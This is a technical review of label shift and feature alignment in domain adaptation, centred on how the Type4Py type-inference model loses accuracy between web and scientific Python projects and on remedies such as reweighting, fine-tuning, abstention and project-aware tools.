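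Take the earlier example of a vulnerability detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and suppose that 10% of the functions in its training data were vulnerable. In a new code base an unknown share π is vulnerable, and the detector will flag a share of

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π).

Suppose it flags 575 of 10,000 functions, or 5.75%. Solving for π gives

π = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01.

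So 1% of the functions are vulnerable, a figure obtained without labeling any of them. The correction multiplies the probability of "vulnerable" by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and that of "safe" by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, then rescales the two to sum to 1. A predicted 50% probability of "vulnerable" drops to 8.3%.

With more classes, the same calculation becomes a system of linear equations, **C***w* = *μ*. The entry C_ij is the share of source examples that belong to class *j* and that the model assigns to class *i*. The vector *μ* holds the share of target examples assigned to each class, and *w* holds the unknown ratios P_T(*y*)/P_S(*y*).

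The model doesn't have to be accurate, but **C** must be invertible. In the two-class case, this means recall and the false-alarm rate must differ, since a detector that flags both classes equally often gives no information about their proportions. Every class in the target domain must also occur in the source domain. The estimate also depends on the rates staying the same across domains. If the false-alarm rate in the new code base were 6% instead of 5%, the detector would flag 6.74% of functions and the estimate of π would be 2.3%, more than twice the true value.

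Type inference is much harder because it has thousands of classes. Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error, and the bound grows as the smallest eigenvalue of **C** shrinks. Even for a perfect classifier, that eigenvalue is only the frequency of the rarest class. If the rarest type makes up one in 10,000 examples, their guarantee applies only above roughly 200 billion labelled source examples. The method may well work with far fewer, especially for common types, but without that guarantee.

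### Why alignment conflicts with unequal class frequencies

Suppose that 50% of source examples and 10% of target examples are positive, and that perfect alignment gives the features the same distribution in both domains. The label predictor uses only the features, so it must predict "positive" equally often in both.

If a classifier labels 30 of 100 examples positive and 50 really are, it has missed at least 20. In general, its error rate is at least the gap between the share it predicts and the true share. These are the lowest possible error rates, in percent:

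| Share predicted positive in both domains | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0% | 50 | 10 | 60 |

No choice brings the sum below 40 percentage points. Training penalises mistakes on the source, which pushes the classifier towards the first row, where its target error is at least 40%. Always answering "negative" would give a target error of only 10%.

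The argument extends to any number of classes. The two error rates must sum to at least

½ Σ |P_S(*y*) − P_T(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over all classes. This quantity is called the total variation distance. Suppose that strings, integers and arrays make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the source and 30%, 30% and 40% of the target. The limit is then ½(30 + 0 + 30) = 30 points. Imperfect alignment softens it: if the feature distributions still differ by a total variation of 10 points, the prediction rates can differ by up to 10 points as well, and the limit falls to 20.

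Zhao and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for two classes, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (√JS(labels) − √JS(features))².

The formula applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. Zhao and colleagues measure the divergence with logarithms to base 2, so its maximum is 1. In the example with 50% and 10% positives, JS(labels) is 0.147 and the formula gives only 7 points, much less than the 40 from counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit isn't always the tightest, and they show that using a separate feature extractor for each domain doesn't avoid the limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to any number of classes and to a variant of DANN whose domain classifier also receives the model's predictions.

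Alignment does even more damage under a pure prior-probability shift. For two classes, Peng and Zhang prove that perfectly aligned features contain no information about the class. Each domain's feature distribution mixes the same two class distributions in different proportions, so the mixtures can be equal only if the two class distributions are equal. Perfect alignment would therefore leave the model unable to tell the classes apart, when it needed only a correction of its output probabilities.

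Real training doesn't reach perfect alignment, but experiments show the same tendency. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on handwritten and photographed digits whose frequencies differed between datasets. Target accuracy rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. Peng and Zhang used Amazon product reviews with equal numbers of both classes in the source and a 3:1 ratio in the target. DANN did worse than no adaptation on all 12 pairs of domains, averaging 79.4% accuracy against 82.7%. In earlier experiments by Ganin and colleagues, DANN had improved accuracy on reviews from the same collection, but according to Peng and Zhang, those experiments used the same class proportions in both domains, which a user can't arrange without target labels.

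### Reweighting the classes before alignment

The proposed fix aligns the target features with those of a source reweighted so that each class has the same frequency as in the target. If 50% of source examples and 10% of target examples are positive, source positives get a weight of 0.2 and source negatives 1.8. The label predictor can then predict "positive" for 10% of both the reweighted source and the target without making any mistakes.

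Tachet des Combes and colleagues base their version on generalised label shift, the assumption that within each class the *features* have the same distribution in both domains. Ordinary label shift requires this of the inputs, which is rarely realistic. Under the generalised version, NumPy code and Flask code can look quite different as long as the extractor maps a string parameter to similar features in both. If the assumption holds, the source and target error rates sum to at most twice the source error rate on the class the model recognises worst. For a model that gets no more than 5% of any class wrong on the source, the two error rates would sum to at most 10%.

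Their modification of DANN, called IWDAN, estimates the class weights during training. After each pass through the data, it builds a confusion matrix from the source predictions and updates the weights by comparing this matrix with the target predictions, as Lipton and colleagues do. The domain classifier's loss then scales each source example's contribution by the weight of its class.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues first tested IWDAN on ordinary image datasets, where it beat DANN by an average of 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They then made the class frequencies less equal by discarding 70% of the source examples from half of the classes, and the average gains grew to between 5.6 and 9.3 points. On household and office objects, for example, accuracy was 51.3% without adaptation, 51.8% with DANN, 57.6% with IWDAN and 60.9% with IWDAN given the true class weights. These figures are the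 best test accuracy reached during training, which probably favours DANN because its accuracy tends to fall as training continues.

Peng and Zhang's version also adjusts the final predictions by the estimated weights. It raised DANN's average accuracy on the product reviews from 79.4% to 83.3%. Accuracy without adaptation was 82.7%, so most of the gain came from undoing the harm done by ordinary alignment.

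Matching the frequencies doesn't ensure that alignment pairs the right classes. In the example with the shifted number ranges, both domains are half positive, so all the weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The features align perfectly, but the error rates still sum to 100%.

The method cannot handle classes that are missing from the source. Computing their weights would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting of the source can produce examples of a type such as `scipy.sparse.csr_matrix`. Alignment still pushes the features of sparse matrices towards those of types in the source, such as dictionaries. The model then labels sparse matrices as dictionaries, and because the confusion matrix has no row or column for sparse matrices, these predictions raise the estimated frequency of dictionaries. If 20% of the target's parameters have unseen types, the target error is at least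 20% whatever the weights. A class that occurs only in the source is harmless in principle, since its weight is zero.

### Attempts on source code

No published study appears to have tested importance weighting, confusion-matrix correction or class-weighted alignment on code from different application domains. The closest work is on cross-project defect prediction, where a model trained on some projects predicts which files or modules in another project are likely to contain bugs. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) describes a 2012 overview by Turhan that listed both covariate shift and prior-probability shift but did not test a remedy. The mapping study also includes instance weighting among the field's techniques.

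The results are modest or hard to interpret. An informal post on a laboratory's blog, *Algorithm* (2012), reports a test of kernel mean matching, which chooses importance weights so that the average features of the weighted source match those of the target. After tuning, the method improved predictions by about 2% on data from five open-source projects, and it took over two hours with 10,000 training examples. The post calls the method "beautiful on mathematics" but questions whether it suits the task.

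Limsettho, Bennin and their co-authors estimated the share of defective modules in the target project, then added synthetic examples to the training data to reverse the estimated proportions. For example, if 20% of the target's modules were estimated to be defective, 80% of the training examples would be. They report better overall performance on 14 open-source projects. Reversing the proportions makes the model more likely to predict defects, which can be useful when defects are rare, but it is the opposite of the correction for prior-probability shift. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) cites a defect-prediction method that weights training examples for differences in features and classes together.

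In vulnerability detection, class proportions often differ between training and use because researchers choose the training proportions. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) notes that training groups with a ratio of roughly 1:3 distort a model's probabilities when only 4.4% of functions are vulnerable in practice. If the ratio means one vulnerable function to three safe ones, and nothing else differs, the correction for known proportions would reduce a predicted probability of 50% to about 12%.

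## Type inference between web and scientific-computing projects: the measured loss

Type4Py infers types in scientific code less accurately after training on web projects than after training on other scientific projects. Gruner and colleagues measured an F1 score of 49.1% after training on web projects and 55.3% after training on scientific ones, a loss of 6.2 percentage points. When they trained Type4Py on a general collection of Python projects instead, the loss was 14.2 points. Part of the loss comes from types that never occur in the training data, but Type4Py also does worse on types that do occur there.

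### How Type4Py predicts a type

Type4Py predicts the types of variables, return values and parameters. Mir and colleagues extract identifiers, code context and visible types as clues. For a parameter, the identifiers include the names of all the function's parameters. The code context is the statements that use the parameter, which Type4Py cuts to a small window of tokens if they are long. The visible types include those available only through indirect imports. A vector marks which of the 1,024 most frequent visible types in the training data are present, and all others share a single entry.

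Type4Py uses Word2Vec to turn each word into a vector of 100 numbers, with similar vectors for words used in similar contexts. It then runs two LSTMs, one on the identifiers and one on the code context. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Type4Py joins the two summaries to the vector of visible types, and a final layer maps the result to a point with 1,536 coordinates.

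Training uses three examples at a time: an example *a*, an example *p* of the same type and an example *n* of a different type. The triplet loss is

L = max(0, *m* + ‖*a* − *p*‖ − ‖*a* − *n*‖),

where the margin *m* is 2. Suppose two array parameters are 1 unit apart and a string parameter is 2.5 units from the first. The loss is then 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, and training moves the arrays together and the string away. The loss reaches 0 once the string is at least 2 units further from the first array than the second array is.

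To predict a type, Type4Py finds the ten nearest training points. Each point at distance *d* adds about 1/*d*² to the score of its own type. If the nearest point is a string at distance 0.5, the next two are arrays at distance 1, and the rest are too far away to matter, the string adds 4 and the arrays add 2 in total. Type4Py suggests `str` with a probability of 67%.

In Mir and colleagues' own tests, the first suggestion was exactly right for 75.8% of examples. This fell to 72.7% without identifiers, 67.9% without code context and 65.4% without visible types. Code context and visible types, the two inputs that matter most, depend heavily on which libraries a project uses, so a change of domain could plausibly reduce accuracy substantially.

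### The projects and the split

Gruner and colleagues built the experiment's dataset, *CrossDomainTypes4Py*, from repositories they collected in January 2021. It lists 3,129 web projects, which depend on Flask, and 4,783 scientific projects, which depend on NumPy. It includes only projects that also depend on mypy, a tool that checks type annotations, because these are likely to contain annotations. The developers' annotations serve as the correct answers.

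The general collection comes from Mir, Latoškinas and Gousios (2021), in *ManyTypes4Py*, who gathered 5,382 projects that depend on mypy, whatever their application area.

Python projects contain a lot of copied code. Gruner and colleagues started with 2.79 million Python files from the two domains and had 636,516 left after removing duplicates. They compared files across datasets as well as within them, so that a network trained on a file from a web project would not be tested on a copy of it from a scientific one.

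Gruner and colleagues randomly assigned each project that depends on both Flask and NumPy to one of the two domains, so the web data still contain some numerical code. The loss would probably be larger without this overlap.

They also left out the types `Any` and `None` and the return types of trivial methods such as `__len__`, and they simplified deeply nested types. That left 341,029 samples from web projects and 682,354 from scientific ones. Each sample is one annotated parameter, variable or return value.

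They then split each dataset by project, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. ManyTypes4Py was originally split by file. Of its 5,382 projects, 4,913 have files in the training set and 3,796 have files in the test set, so at least 3,327 projects, or 88% of those in the test set, must have files in both. Gruner and colleagues found that a file-level split raised F1 by 7 points, which is more than the loss from web to scientific code.

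### Scores on scientific code

Each comparison involves two versions of Type4Py, one trained on the source domain and one on scientific projects. Both predict types in scientific projects that neither has trained on. These are the F1 scores in percent, first for all types and then for known types only, meaning types that occur in the training data:

| Comparison | Training data | All types | Known types |
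|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web projects | 49.06 | 66.05 |
| Web | Scientific projects | 55.27 | 69.98 |
| General | General projects | 45.19 | 62.29 |
| General | Scientific projects | 59.34 | 72.97 |

The loss was more than twice as large after general training as after web training, even though the general training set was larger (398,152 samples, compared with 251,064). Gruner and colleagues had expected general training to transfer better because ManyTypes4Py covers many kinds of software. General training is also the more realistic case, since a company would probably install a ready-made model and use it in all its departments.

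The score after scientific training also differs by 4.1 points between the comparisons. The domain is the same in both, but removing duplicates against the web data left a slightly different set of scientific files than removing them against the general data. The selection of files alone may therefore move the score by several points.

Gruner and colleagues trained each version three times, and the scores had standard deviations of at most 0.17 points. Both losses are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between training runs, not for how much the loss would vary with another random split of the projects. The 6.2-point figure is therefore less precise than it looks.

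### The loss on web code

The same group later published scores for the opposite direction. Elkobi, Gruner and colleagues (2023), in *TIPICAL*, extended Type4Py so that it withholds uncertain predictions, and ran the original system for comparison. The original's F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Training data | Tested on web projects | Tested on scientific projects |
|---|---|---|
| Web projects | 49.33 | 47.20 |
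| Scientific projects | 47.41 | 55.35 |

Training on web code instead of scientific code lowers the score on scientific code by 8.2 points here, somewhat more than in the first study. The reverse mismatch lowers the score on web code by only 1.9 points and makes no difference for known types, where F1 is 67.2% after either kind of training. Gruner and colleagues had left out the scores for this direction because they considered the differences slight, and wrote that their conclusions held in both directions. By these figures, the loss on web code is less than a quarter of the loss on scientific code.

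The difference in training-set size may explain much of this asymmetry. The scientific set has 476,768 samples, nearly twice as many as the web set. If more data helps on any kind of code, the larger scientific set increases the apparent loss on scientific code and reduces it on web code. If the extra data also adds the same number of points on both test sets, averaging the two losses cancels the effect of size and leaves a rough estimate of 5 points for the loss from domain mismatch. Gruner and colleagues left the effect of dataset size to future work.

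Loss can be measured in two ways from the table. On scientific code, the web-trained version scores 8.2 points lower than the version trained on scientific projects. But its own score drops only 2.1 points, from 49.3% on new web projects to 47.2% on scientific code. The score of the version trained on general projects does not drop; Elkobi and colleagues report 44.7% on general projects and 45.3% on scientific ones. For these two versions of Type4Py, a test on new projects from the source domain would have predicted the score on scientific code fairly well, but it would not have shown how much better a version trained on scientific code could do.

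The model trained on scientific-computing projects scores 7.9 points lower on web code than on scientific code, but training on web projects would have recovered only 1.9 of those points. Most of the drop must therefore have a cause other than domain mismatch, such as web code being harder to predict or the web training set being smaller.

### Types missing from the training data

The scientific test set in the web comparison contains 148,732 samples with 14,960 different types. Gruner and colleagues counted how many of these types occur in each training set:

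| Training data | Test types covered | Test samples covered | Samples with an unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web projects | 2,391 | 110,362 | 25.8% |
| Scientific projects | 3,595 | 119,026 | 20.0% |

The web training data lacks 84% of the types found in the scientific-computing projects, but these types account for only 26% of the samples because most of them are rare. Improving the network alone could not raise accuracy above 74.2%. That would require adding types to the training data or changing how the network suggests them.

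Most of these gaps have little to do with the change of domain. Even the scientific training set leaves a fifth of the samples uncovered, because many projects define their own classes. Training on web projects instead raises that share by 5.8 percentage points. Of the 61,978 samples from web test projects, the web training set covers 43,688 and the scientific set covers 43,738. The scientific set probably does as well here, despite its different subject matter, because it is larger.

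In the general comparison, about 27% of the scientific samples have a type that is missing from ManyTypes4Py. With scientific training data, the share of samples with a missing type is about 14%, according to Elkobi and colleagues' figures. This 13-point difference, compared with 5.8 points in the web comparison, helps explain why general training did so badly.

Gruner and colleagues then recalculated F1 without the samples that had unseen types. The score after web training rose by 16.99 points, from 49.06% to 66.05%. They attribute this gain to general training in their text, but their results table shows that it came from web training. The loss shrank from 6.2 to 3.9 points in the web comparison and from 14.2 to 10.7 in the general one.

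The 6.2-point loss cannot be split into 2.3 points from unseen types and 3.9 from the network's poorer predictions, because each point in the second set of scores represents fewer samples. It is also unclear which samples Gruner and colleagues removed. If they scored each version on the types in its own training data, the scientific version was scored on 8,664 more samples than the web version, most of them probably with rare types, and the two scores are not directly comparable.

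Type4Py always gets unseen types wrong, so its accuracy on all samples should equal the share of samples whose types it has seen multiplied by its accuracy on that share. For web training, 74.2% times 69.5% gives 51.6%, which matches the reported figure. For scientific training, 80.0% times 73.6% gives 58.9%, but the reported accuracy is 58.2%. The mismatch is larger in the general comparison, where the expected accuracy after scientific training is 65.9% and the reported accuracy is 62.7%.

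The most likely explanation is that Gruner and colleagues scored both versions on the types known to the source-trained one. If so, the samples are the same and the loss can be divided between known and unseen types. Web training lowers accuracy by 6.6 points in total. On the 74.2% of samples with known types, it lowers accuracy by 4.1 points, which contributes about 3 points to the total. The other 3.5 or so come from types that only scientific training covers. The same calculation for general training, where the total loss is 14.6 points, also gives a roughly even split. Unseen types therefore seem to cause about half of the loss, assuming the scores were calculated this way.

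### Common and rare types

Gruner and colleagues call a type common if it occurs at least 100 times in a dataset. In the scientific test set, 332 common types account for 70% of the samples and 14,628 rare types for the other 30%. Type4Py does far better on the common ones, as these F1 scores in percent show:

| Comparison | Training data | Common types | Rare types | Rare types, known only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
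| Web | Web projects | 75.46 | 12.35 | 45.52 |
| Web | Scientific projects | 80.25 | 22.66 | 48.80 |
| General | General projects | 73.23 | 8.32 | 33.92 |
| General | Scientific projects | 82.55 | 31.40 | 55.02 |

After general training, F1 is 73.23% on common types and 8.32% on rare ones. This gap is much larger than any effect of domain, and it remains large even after training on scientific projects.

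Both rare and common types lose points when the domain changes, but rare types lose more. They lose 10.3 points in the web comparison and 23.1 in the general one, while common types lose 4.8 and 9.3. Gruner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss is independent of how frequent a type is.

Removing the unseen types reduces the loss on rare types to 3.3 points in the web comparison, so most of that loss came from unseen types. In the general comparison, the loss is still 21.1 points. The network does badly there even on rare types it has seen, perhaps because ManyTypes4Py contains only a few examples of types that are more frequent in scientific code.

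Rare types include classes that a project defines for itself, but also unusual combinations of ordinary types. Gruner and colleagues give the example of a method from ManyTypes4Py with these parameters:

```python
def __init__(self,
             all_tables=None,
             tables_with_strings=None,
             database_directory=None):
```

The first two are dictionaries that map strings to lists of strings (`Dict[str, List[str]]`). Type4Py suggested `List[str]` for one and `Optional[str]` for the other. It correctly identified `database_directory` as a `str`. The suggestion for `all_tables` includes part of the right type, but it counts as completely wrong because the score only credits exact matches.

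### Unfamiliar words and imports

New domains bring new words, such as the names of functions and variables in numerical code. Word2Vec can't produce a vector for a word that was missing from its training text, and Type4Py then loses whatever information the word carried. Gruner and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Word2Vec on three collections of code, while Type4Py itself still learned types only from the source domain:

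| Code used to train Word2Vec | Words without a vector, web comparison | F1 | Words without a vector, general comparison | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source training set | 7.6% | 48.57 | 5.6% | 44.88 |
| Source and scientific training sets | 1.8% | 49.06 | 1.3% | 45.19 |
| All data from both | 0.9% | 49.25 | 0.8% | 45.22 |

Eliminating most of the unknown words raised F1 by only 0.7 points after web training and 0.3 after general training. The main results use the middle row, so the web-trained version already had word vectors based partly on scientific code. With vectors from web code alone, its loss would be 6.7 points instead of 6.2.

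The experiment by Gruner and colleagues supports the conclusion that vectors for new words help little by themselves. A vector for `eigenvalues` places the word near others that appear in similar contexts, but the network still has no annotated example to learn the parameter's type from. Annotated examples that contain the new words might help more. The experiment doesn't support the researchers' broader conclusion that the important information isn't in the domain-specific vocabulary and that the problem needs no further work.

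The list of visible types also depends on the domain. ManyTypes4Py and the scientific projects share only 502 of their 1,024 most frequent visible types. But using a list from the other domain made no significant difference to the results. This is surprising because removing visible types altogether lowered Type4Py's score by 10.4 points in Mir and colleagues' tests. Perhaps the 502 shared types include most of the useful ones.

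### Differences between projects and between domains

To find out how far the features differ, Gruner and colleagues took the points that Type4Py's final layer produces and, as for the proxy A-distance, trained a classifier to tell two datasets apart. They report its F1 score, which is higher when the datasets are easier to distinguish:

| Training set | Test set | Classifier's F1, in percent |
|---|---|---|
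| Web | Web | 72 |
| Web | Scientific | 71 |
| Scientific | Scientific | 62 |
| Scientific | Web | 72 |
| General | General | 70 |
| General | Scientific | 71 |

The web training and test sets differ only in which projects they contain, yet the classifier separates them as well as it separates web projects from scientific ones. By this measure, moving to new web projects changes the features about as much as moving to scientific projects does. Only the scientific training and test sets are clearly more alike.

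Gruner and colleagues inferred from these scores that Type4Py should do about as well on new projects within ManyTypes4Py as it does across domains. Elkobi and colleagues' results are consistent with this inference. Training on general projects gave scores of 44.7% on general projects and 45.3% on scientific ones.

The high scores within a domain may have another cause. The triplet loss gathers training examples of the same type into tight groups, and new examples may fit those groups less closely. The classifier could therefore be detecting which examples Type4Py trained on, as well as differences between projects. Comparing the web and scientific test sets would avoid this problem, because Type4Py trained on neither, but Gruner and colleagues don't report that comparison. F1 also depends on the proportions of the two classes, so small differences between rows may mean little.

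The scores also don't show which kind of shift has occurred. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruner and colleagues identified a prior-probability shift and probably a covariate shift. The published version refers only to dataset shift, which is safer. The types clearly occur in different proportions, but the scores don't show whether the inputs within each type also differ, because the classifier receives examples of all types together. If strings and arrays produce different features, a change in their proportions is enough to make two datasets distinguishable.

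### How far the results extend

All of these measurements are of one system, Type4Py. The losses from unseen types should apply to any method that can only suggest types from its training data, but the losses on known types may depend on Type4Py's design. These losses don't apply to *Typify*, which has no training domain.

The choice of projects also limits the results. Other pairs of domains could be much more or less similar. Requiring mypy favours projects whose developers care about types. Gruner and colleagues could score predictions only where those developers had annotated the code, but a type-inference tool is most useful where annotations are missing.

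## Remedies tried on the type-inference system

Gruner and colleagues tried two ways to recover the points Type4Py loses on scientific code. Feature alignment did not help. Fine-tuning on labelled scientific projects brought Type4Py close to the score it reaches when trained on scientific code from the start.

### Alignment with DANN and WDGRL

Gruner and colleagues attached DANN's domain classifier or WDGRL's critic to the output of Type4Py's last layer. They trained it together with Type4Py, using the hyperparameters proposed in the original papers. The triplet loss takes the place of L_y:

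L = L_triplet + λ L_align.

Neither method improved the results, and scores fell on both common and rare types. Gruner and colleagues present the scores in a chart but don't state the size of the decreases in their text or explain why alignment failed. The explanations that follow are inferences from the theory and from their other measurements.

The settings are an obvious possible cause. Those in the original papers were chosen for other networks and data, and a suitable λ depends on both. For example, the Wasserstein distance has the same units as the features, so it doubles if a network spreads its points twice as far apart. The triplet loss also differs from an ordinary classification loss because it is exactly zero for three examples that already satisfy the margin. Only the alignment loss then moves those points, until they no longer satisfy the margin.

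Differences in type frequencies between the domains may also have done harm. With perfect alignment, the source and target error rates must sum to at least the total variation distance between the domains' type frequencies. Unseen types alone make that distance at least 25.8 points. But Type4Py gets samples with unseen types wrong even without alignment, so these types can't explain why alignment made the results worse. Any extra errors due to this lower bound would have to come from types that appear in both domains in different proportions, such as strings and arrays.

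Unseen types could still reduce accuracy indirectly. Alignment trains the network to move sparse matrices towards web types, but the same network also places ordinary arrays, which tend to have similar names and appear in similar statements. It can hardly move one group without moving the other, so an array parameter that Type4Py used to classify correctly may end up among dictionaries.

The nearest-neighbour vote may make such shifts more harmful. The web training data contain 7,588 types, 7,356 of them rare, and only ten nearby points decide each prediction, so a small displacement can change the predicted type. Alignment also matches only the overall distributions, and with thousands of small groups it can match the wrong ones in many ways.

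Type4Py's features may also have contained little domain difference to remove, since the classifier that Gruner and colleagues trained on them separated web training projects from new web projects, not just from scientific ones. If it relied on how tightly Type4Py groups its training examples, DANN's domain classifier could learn to do the same. Training the network to fool that classifier would then loosen the groups that the triplet loss is meant to tighten.

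An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Choose λ using labelled scientific validation code | Unsuitable settings |
| Remove samples whose type occurs in only one domain | Unseen types |
| Resample the web examples to match scientific type frequencies | Different type frequencies |
| Replace the vote with a trained classifier | Nearest-neighbour prediction |
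| Align web training projects with new web projects | Little difference between domains |

The search for λ should come first and be repeated in every later condition, because a bad value could hide the effect of the other changes. It should include λ = 0 (no alignment) to show how much alignment adds within each condition, since some changes, such as removing unseen types, raise the score with or without it. If alignment starts to help once the unseen types are gone, they were probably the obstacle. If it helps only after resampling, the obstacle was probably the type frequencies. The last row is a control. If alignment fails even between two sets of web projects, it has a problem unrelated to application domains.

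Several of these steps use target labels, so they would serve only to diagnose the failure.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave similar results to training on scientific projects alone, in both the web and the general comparison. Gruner and colleagues recommend that users collect labelled data from their own domain and fine-tune on it.

It is unclear how much data a user would need. The scientific training set in the web comparison has nearly 477,000 samples, and Gruner and colleagues report no results for smaller amounts. Their dataset has about 143 samples per scientific project, so an organisation with 20 annotated projects would have about 2,900 samples, or 0.6% of the scientific training set.

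It is also unclear whether training on web code contributed anything. A model trained only on scientific code did about as well, so the scientific labels may have been enough. One could test this by training pairs of models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scientific samples, starting one model in each pair from the web-trained parameters and the other from random ones. The difference in performance within each pair would measure the value of pretraining. If pretraining helps at all, it should help most when labels are scarce, which is when a user would want it.

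Labelled examples can also help Type4Py without further training. It predicts types by a vote among stored examples, so adding scientific examples to the store lets it predict their types. This could help considerably, since unseen types seem to cause about half of the loss after web training. The fine-tuned model probably could not have matched the scientific one without scientific examples in its store. Testing the web-trained network with only the store updated would show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

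### Withholding uncertain predictions

A tool that inserts annotations automatically can do more harm with a wrong type than good with a right one. Elkobi and colleagues therefore designed their extension of Type4Py, TIPICAL, to abstain when it is uncertain. TIPICAL averages the training points of each type to get a centre for that type. For a new example, it finds the two nearest centres, at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, and computes the gap

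Δ*d* = *d*₂ − *d*₁.

TIPICAL predicts the type with the nearest centre if the gap between the distances to the two nearest centres is large enough, and otherwise abstains. The threshold is the value that gives the highest F1 on validation examples. If the nearest centre is that of `str`, at distance 0.8, and the next is that of `dict`, at 0.9, the gap is only 0.1 and TIPICAL would probably abstain. If the next centre is instead at 2.3, the gap is 1.5 and it would predict `str`. Unseen types have no centre of their own, and their examples tend to lie between the centres of other types, where the gap is small.

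TIPICAL's F1 averaged 79.5% over eight runs, compared with 49.0% for Type4Py. But TIPICAL made a prediction for only 34% of samples on average, and its score covers only those, while Type4Py's score covers all samples. Abstention did filter out most unseen types, with TIPICAL withholding its prediction for about 93% of the samples that had an unseen type.

TIPICAL also withheld or missed many types that Type4Py gets right. In every run, it gave the correct type for between 25% and 29% of all samples, whereas Type4Py's F1 over all samples ranged from 44% to 59%. Elkobi and colleagues report a loss of 3.5% of samples, but they count only the correct predictions that the threshold removed. Even without a threshold, choosing the nearest centre is right for just 28% to 34% of samples, probably because a single average represents a varied type poorly. For example, user names and file paths are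 both strings, but their average may be close to neither.

A fairer comparison would let Type4Py abstain too. Its vote already produces a probability for each suggestion, so one could keep the most confident third of its predictions and compare their F1 with TIPICAL's.

Four of the eight runs are labelled as cross-domain, and two of those scored higher than the runs trained on the target domain. TIPICAL scored 87.4% on scientific code after training on general projects, but 64.3% after training on scientific code. It scored 88.7% on web code after training on scientific projects, but 77.5% after training on web code. How often TIPICAL abstained explains part of the difference. The four runs in which it predicted types for less than a third of samples all scored above 86%, and the other four scored below 78%.

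There is probably a more basic problem. The share of samples with unseen types depends only on the training and test sets, so the counts from Gruner and colleagues show what it should be for each pair. In all four cross-domain runs, the reported share fits a test on the training domain instead of the target domain:

| Run, as labelled | Reported share | Expected for the target domain | Expected for the training domain |
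|---|---|---|---|
| Web to scientific | 29.5% | 25.8% | 29.5% |
| Scientific to web | 20.0% | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| General to scientific | 31.0% | about 27% | 31.0% |
| Scientific to general | 14.4% | 32.6% | 14.4% |

(The last figure in the table comes from the run in which Elkobi and colleagues trained and tested on scientific code.)

The F1 scores also suggest that TIPICAL was never tested on a new domain in these runs. The 88.7% for scientific to web is close to the 86.2% for training and testing on scientific code, and the 76.8% for web to scientific is close to the 77.5% for web code alone. The published results aren't enough to tell whether the test sets or the labelling caused this. Either way, they don't measure how well abstention works when the domain changes. The original Type4Py's scores in the same study don't show this pattern.

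Abstention and alignment may also work against each other. TIPICAL relies on unseen types falling between the known ones, and alignment would tend to move them out of those gaps because few source examples lie there.

### Tools that take types from the project

Abstaining avoids wrong answers but can't supply a missing type. Several newer tools look for candidate types in the user's project, which can include classes that no training set contains.

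*Typify* follows values through a project. It analyses files in the order set by their imports and records how the code uses each variable. The later tool paper, also called *Typify*, gives the example of a function `collect_items(flag)`. A call to `collect_items(True)` elsewhere in the project shows that `flag` is a `bool`. Inside the function, the code adds the integer 1 to an empty list in one branch and the string "x" in another, so the function returns a list of integers or strings. The method needs no training set, and a class defined in the project is no harder to find than a built-in type.

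On ManyTypes4Py, the general collection of Python projects, this approach gave exactly the right type for 55.9% of samples, compared with 51.2% for Type4Py. On a second dataset their scores were nearly equal, at 44.9% and 45.0%. HiTyper, which combines program analysis with Type4Py's predictions, did better than both, with 65.8% on ManyTypes4Py and 48.9% on the second dataset. But when *Typify* used Type4Py as a fallback for its own low-confidence guesses, it was right for 75% of variables, 60% of parameters and 48% of return values on ManyTypes4Py, or about 69% overall. The combination also predicted about 39% of rare types correctly, compared with 33% for HiTyper and 20% for Type4Py alone.

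The higher scores again depend partly on training data. If no code in the project calls a function, there may be no usage to analyse. The tool then searches an index of annotated code from other projects for similar contexts and suggests the type it finds there. *Typify* lists domain shift among its limitations because unfamiliar libraries and idioms can lead to poor matches. The Type4Py fallback also depends on its training domain, so only the usage analysis is independent of other projects' code.

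*TypeCare*, by Oh and Oh, instead corrects another model's suggestions. It inserts each of the model's ten best candidates into the code and ranks them by how many new errors a type checker reports, fewest first. Ties go to the type whose existing uses in the project look most like the new one, judged by names and surrounding code. When the model's candidates for a parameter vary widely, TypeCare also adds up to three types from similar parameters in the same project. For example, if a parameter called `session` resembles another that a developer has annotated as `DatabaseSession`, that class becomes a candidate even if it was absent from the model's training data.

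TypeCare raised the accuracy of Tiger, a system built on a fine-tuned language model, from 67.8% to 75.8% on parameters and return values from ManyTypes4Py. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 77.5% for user-defined types, but only from 29.2% to 36.0% for types that contain other types, such as `list[int]`.

In effect, TypeCare uses target labels without fine-tuning on them. It takes the extra types from annotations that developers have already written, so a project with no annotations would benefit only from the error check. Even a few annotations seem to help, since developers had annotated only about 12% of parameters and 16% of return values in the ManyTypes4Py test projects.

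### Language models

A general language model can write any type as text, including one that appears only in the code it is given. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 6,000 code snippets from ManyTypes4Py. The type checker mypy checked each result, and the model received any error messages and tried again, up to ten times. Without any training for the task, GPT-4.1-mini exactly matched the developer's type for 70.5% of annotations and o3-mini for 70.2%. Both models passed the type checker more often, with error-free annotations for about 89% of snippets.

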